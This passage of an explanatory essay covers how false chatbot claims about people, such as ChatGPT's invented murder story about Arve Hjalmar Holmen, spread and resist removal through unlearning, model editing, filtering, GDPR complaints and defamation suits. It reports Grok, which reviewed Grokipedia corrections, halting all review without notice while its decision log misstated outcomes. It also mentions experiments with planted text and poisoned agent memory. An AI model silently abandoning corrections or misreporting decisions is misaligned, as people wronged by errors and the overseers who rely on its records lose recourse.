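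Direct messages and shared databases are easier to trace, because one organisation often runs the whole system. It can give every message and stored note an identifier, record which ones were in an agent's context window when the agent made a claim, and rerun the agent without a particular message to see whether it still makes the claim. This provides the comparison with an unexposed control and takes a few extra runs. Nobody can do the same for a rumour that passed from one company's chatbot through several websites into another company's training data.

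## Can a false claim be withdrawn after it has spread?

A person named in a false claim will usually want it removed, even if no one can trace how it spread. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on his behalf. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had invented the crime but correctly stated his home town and the number of his sons. When Holmen wrote to OpenAI, he received a template reply.

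The complaint doesn't suggest that the story had spread. But suppose a neighbour had asked the same question first and posted the answer on a local forum. Removing the story would then take different steps for each route by which it had spread.

### Pages, copies and stored notes

The forum's owner can delete the post in a minute, but a search engine may keep its stored copy until a crawler returns, and other sites may have copied the text. Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine, which preserves old versions of web pages, may have archived it. In Europe, people can ask a search engine to stop showing a page in results for their name, a right that the EU's highest court recognised in 2014 in a case against Google. The page stays online, and it can still appear in searches that don't use the name.

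Partial removal may achieve little. If 20 sites carry the story and each has a 90% chance of taking it down, the chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A search for someone as little known as Holmen might find almost nothing else, so a chatbot could repeat the story from one remaining page.

Whoever runs a shared database can delete the false entry, but agents may already have written other notes based on it. In the experiment with invented products, acceptance of the products hardly changed after the agent promoting them left, because its articles and the other agents' notes remained. An operator with complete logs could delete everything agents wrote after reading the entry, but this would also delete sound work. An operator without such logs has to search for the claim in whatever words the agents used.

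### Unlearning and editing

The surest way to remove a page's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model without that page. Doing this for each request is far too expensive, but a developer can leave the page out of the next model's training data.

Machine unlearning methods change the model's existing weights, which takes less computation than retraining from scratch. In a common version, the developer reverses the usual training step on passages that contain the claim, making the model less likely to predict the next word in them. This soon damages the model's other abilities, so the developer also trains it on text it should retain. That keeps the model useful, but its weights may change very little.

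Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed how easily quantisation can erase such small changes. Quantisation means rounding a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.32 becomes 0.3. Unlearning might move that weight to 0.34, but this also rounds to 0.3. When unlearning was designed to preserve a model's usefulness, models retained on average about 21% of the material they were meant to forget, and 83% after the team rounded their weights to 4 bits.

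Further training can also bring material back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, although nobody could have guessed the tested facts from the others. This is a harsher test than asking whether a chatbot repeats a claim to ordinary users. But companies routinely round weights and fine-tune models, so a claim might return without anyone trying to recover it.

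Knowledge editing replaces a claim instead of suppressing it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated part of a model as a table that links subjects to facts. Let *k* be the list of numbers that represents a subject, *W* the grid of weights that processes it, and *v* the output that would lead to the new answer. The smallest change that produces *v* is:

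new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ/(*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new grid by *k* gives exactly *v*. For another subject, *k*′, the output shifts by (*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*k*′)/(*k*ᵀ*k*). The shift is zero if the lists *k* and *k*′ have nothing in common, but it can be large if they are similar, so an edit about one person could alter answers about someone with a similar name. The published method adjusts the formula to limit this side effect.

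Earlier tests found that such edits succeeded about 96% of the time. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured only 38.5% under more realistic conditions. One reason for the gap was that the earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words at each step, whereas a chatbot has to continue from its own. The methods also failed badly after a thousand successive edits, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily need that many.

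Neither technique suits Holmen's case well. ChatGPT probably made up the murders when he asked, so there may be no passage for it to unlearn. An edit needs a true answer to insert, but the right answer about a private person is usually "I don't know". A developer would do better to train the model to give that answer whenever it lacks information about a person.

Web search can hide a false claim without removing it from the model. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* reports that ChatGPT stopped producing the murder story after an update. According to noyb, this was because the chatbot now searches the internet for people, but noyb and Holmen still worried that the model retained false information about him. A company can also block answers that mention a name. CPO Magazine's *Austrian GDPR Complaint Claims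 OpenAI Refuses to Correct Potentially Libelous ChatGPT Hallucinations* describes noyb's allegation that OpenAI does this instead of correcting its output. A block is quick, but it also stops true answers about the person and anyone else with the same name.

### Why a correction can carry the claim further

A published correction adds another page where the name and the accusation appear together. The story about Holmen first appeared in a single chat. noyb's complaint then printed it in full beside his name, and news organisations in several countries reported it. They all made clear that the story was false, but an AI system that uses those reports may omit that fact, as Bing did with Turley's column.

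The best wording for a correction depends on whether an AI system is trained on it or retrieves it through search. For training, the *Negation Neglect* experiments suggest putting the denial inside the claim. A model learns nothing harmful from "Holmen has never been charged with a crime", but it could from an article that tells the murder story and adds a warning. For retrieval, a correction has to resemble the user's question. If a user asks whether Holmen killed his sons, a search tool may miss a page that never mentions the accusation. A reasonable compromise is to state the accusation once, with the "not" in the same sentence, and leave out the vivid details.

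If hardly anyone has seen an accusation, silence may do less harm than any correction. But the person accused usually can't tell how many people have seen it.

### Grokipedia's stalled corrections

Wikipedia lets readers correct most articles themselves. On Grokipedia, they can only suggest a change and wait for Grok to accept it. Savage (2026), a New York Times reporter, explains in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* that his Grokipedia entry described critical articles and disputes that never existed. A volunteer submitted Savage's blog post about the errors, but Grok rejected it for being too vague and for relying on the unconfirmed word of the article's subject.

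Savage concedes that this is a reasonable general policy, but no independent authority publishes a statement that an imaginary event did not occur. He was able to disprove one of the inventions because it contained an impossible date. Grokipedia claimed that a writer had accused him on 4 August 2020 of quoting selectively from a plea agreement in an article of 30 July, but a Justice Department press release showed that the agreement dated from 19 August. Grok then deleted the passage and this time accepted the blog post as reliable evidence. Savage eventually got it to fix or delete most of the false claims, but an invention without a checkable detail would be harder to disprove.

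By February 2026, Grok was also submitting most of the suggestions itself, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Decisions on suggestions stopped around 24 April. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (Lawfare, 5 August 2026), DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit. They found 13,002 suggestions still waiting and none accepted or rejected in the previous three months. To test whether articles were changing anyway, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes in the text.

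Factual corrections made up 97% of the submissions, and Grok had approved 76.5% of those before it stopped, so a flood of spam does not explain the freeze. The log of past decisions was also unreliable. When a rewrite in March removed passages to which readers had attached suggestions, the log began to show some accepted corrections as rejected, although their contents seemed to remain in the articles.

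People kept reading the site, with DiResta and Robertson citing an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June. They also cite Ahrefs' count of Grokipedia citations in AI answers, but that count appeared in March, so it does not show how often chatbots used the articles during the freeze. The suggestion form also stayed open, and readers kept submitting corrections that went unreviewed. Anyone whose entry contained an error in those months had no working way to appeal, while other companies' chatbots could still retrieve the entry.

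### Stopping a claim at the point of entry

Keeping a false claim out of a corpus or search index avoids the need to remove it later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach on training data by filtering text related to biological weapons out of a corpus and training models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of later training on the missing subject, more than ten times better than models treated after training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use the same information when it appeared in the context window, so the filter only protected against learning it in training.

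That filter looked for a topic, which software can recognise from vocabulary. A false report of a murder conviction uses the same words as a true one, so a filter for falsehoods will make more mistakes. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 pages are false, and a filter catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the true ones. It removes 1,800 false pages and 4,900 true ones. The false share falls from 2% to about 0.2%, but nearly three-quarters of the removed pages were true.

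Filters vary widely in how much harmless text they remove or flag. The general quality filters that Graf and colleagues tried removed ordinary comments almost as often as planted text. Alber and colleagues, who poisoned a medical dataset, tested a screen that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and their combined accuracy score implies that about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. That is a good result, but it depends on having a reliable database, and no such database exists for checking false claims that a private person committed a crime.

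Machine-written text is easier to remove than false text, but removing it may not reduce the share of text that is false. Suppose a third of pages are machine-written, and a detector catches 72% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written pages. It removes about 24,700 pages out of every 100,000. If machine-written and human-written pages are false equally often, the share of false pages among those left is unchanged. The filter would still help against errors that circulate mainly in machine-written text, such as chatbots' false answers about obscure people.

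Screening before indexing protects every later search with one decision, but the NAVER researchers who proposed it have not measured how well it works. For groups of agents, a one-sentence warning that supplied information may be unreliable recovers some of the lost accuracy with almost no overhead.

A system can also prefer sources whose origin it knows. This worked well in the experiment on shared agent memory if the provenance labels were accurate. However, it disadvantages people who are right but have no institution behind them. Grok followed this kind of rule when it first rejected Savage's blog post, even though he was the person best placed to know that the events had never happened.

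Since August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia have been able to nominate suspected machine-written articles for rapid deletion. In March 2026 they banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article content, except when people copy-edit their own text or translate from another language's Wikipedia. Software flags possible AI-generated text and, since September 2026, citations that may come from a chatbot. Anyone who pastes text containing a chatbot's hidden formatting also sees a warning.

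These checks are best at catching careless copying, and someone who retypes a fluent answer may pass them all. They can also flag text that a person wrote. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) used detectors set to flag 1% of older, human-written articles. The detectors flagged about 5% of roughly 3,000 new articles, or about 150. At that setting, about 30 of the 150 could have been written by people. Deleting articles on a detector's result alone would therefore be unfair, and English Wikipedia also relies on editors' judgement. The ban doesn't apply to other editions, so it does little to protect the small ones that contain the most uncorrected machine translation.

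### European data-protection rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb argues that ChatGPT's answer about Holmen broke this rule. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune its model, and suggested a fine.

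An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). The duty to correct data means little if a company can avoid it by building a system that it cannot correct. But the law requires only reasonable steps, and retraining a large model to fix one birthday would hardly be reasonable.

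No regulator had settled the point in either case. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the birthday complaint moved from Austria to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office, and was still pending 19 months after noyb filed it. Holmen's complaint moved from Norway to the same Irish regulator, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing.

Finding out what a company holds is slow too. In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used to train any model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) issued its decision in the case more than three years after the request. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones also began investigating ChatGPT's early models in 2023. PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* reports their joint findings.

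Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the only final European penalty over ChatGPT's launch period, a €15 million fine from Italy's regulator. The regulator objected to OpenAI's legal basis for training, its privacy information, its handling of a data breach and its lack of age checks. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 but did not immediately publish its reasons.

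Regulators have had more success keeping data out of models. In 2024 Ireland's regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Meta paused similar plans for nearly a year and added safeguards before it resumed. Italy's temporary ban in 2023 led OpenAI to let people opt out of having their data used for training. These steps don't remove claims that a model has already learned.

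### Defamation claims

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. ChatGPT said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been convicted of bribery, when he had helped to expose the bribery. His lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023, but he dropped the matter in early 2024, so no court ruled on the claim.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI over a false claim by ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it answered that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings about errors. It also found that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters could not recover damages. The journalist had checked the claim and never published it, and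 Walters hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction. Someone whose employer believed a similar answer might have a stronger case.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled in August 2025. He then sued Google, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the company's attempt to have the suit dismissed failed on 24 July 2026.

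In American defamation suits, public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's attempt to prove this partly from what Google's own AI allegedly wrote about Google. This evidence seems weak, because a chatbot that makes up facts about Starbuck can also make up claims about Google's motives.

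An ignored complaint is a more promising way to show what the company knew. James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 the summaries stated he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. He alleges that they kept making false statements until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about the problem. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. The series is about Keene befriending a suspected serial killer who is serving a life sentence, so the summaries may have confused the two men.

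*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes a German case in which Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court held Google legally liable, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026), and Google is contesting the ruling.

### Who answers for a borrowed claim

Suppose ChatGPT invents an accusation, a user posts it and Google's AI Overview repeats it. In many countries, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is responsible for the repetition, even if they name the source. The accused person could therefore sue Google over its summary without proving that the claim began with ChatGPT. They would need to trace the claim back to ChatGPT mainly if they wanted OpenAI to pay for the harm that Google's repetition caused.

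Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for information provided by others. A company whose chatbot quotes a web page can therefore argue that the page's author is responsible. That argument is weaker when the chatbot writes its own sentence, and weaker still when the cited page does not support that sentence, as Keene alleges. Courts have not settled how the protection applies when AI systems wrote both the page and the summary.

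The GDPR comes closer to dealing with information that has been passed on. An organisation that has to erase data it made public must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using copies. When it corrects or erases data, it must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. noyb asked for similar notices to everyone who had received the answer about Holmen. But a company doesn't know which users pasted an answer into a forum or which crawlers collected the page, so the notices would probably reach only those who got the answer directly from the company.

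In practice, the person accused has to contact each company separately and then check whether its chatbot still repeats the claim. A single answer without the accusation is poor evidence that the claim is gone, because answers vary by chance. If a chatbot still produces the accusation 5% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it.
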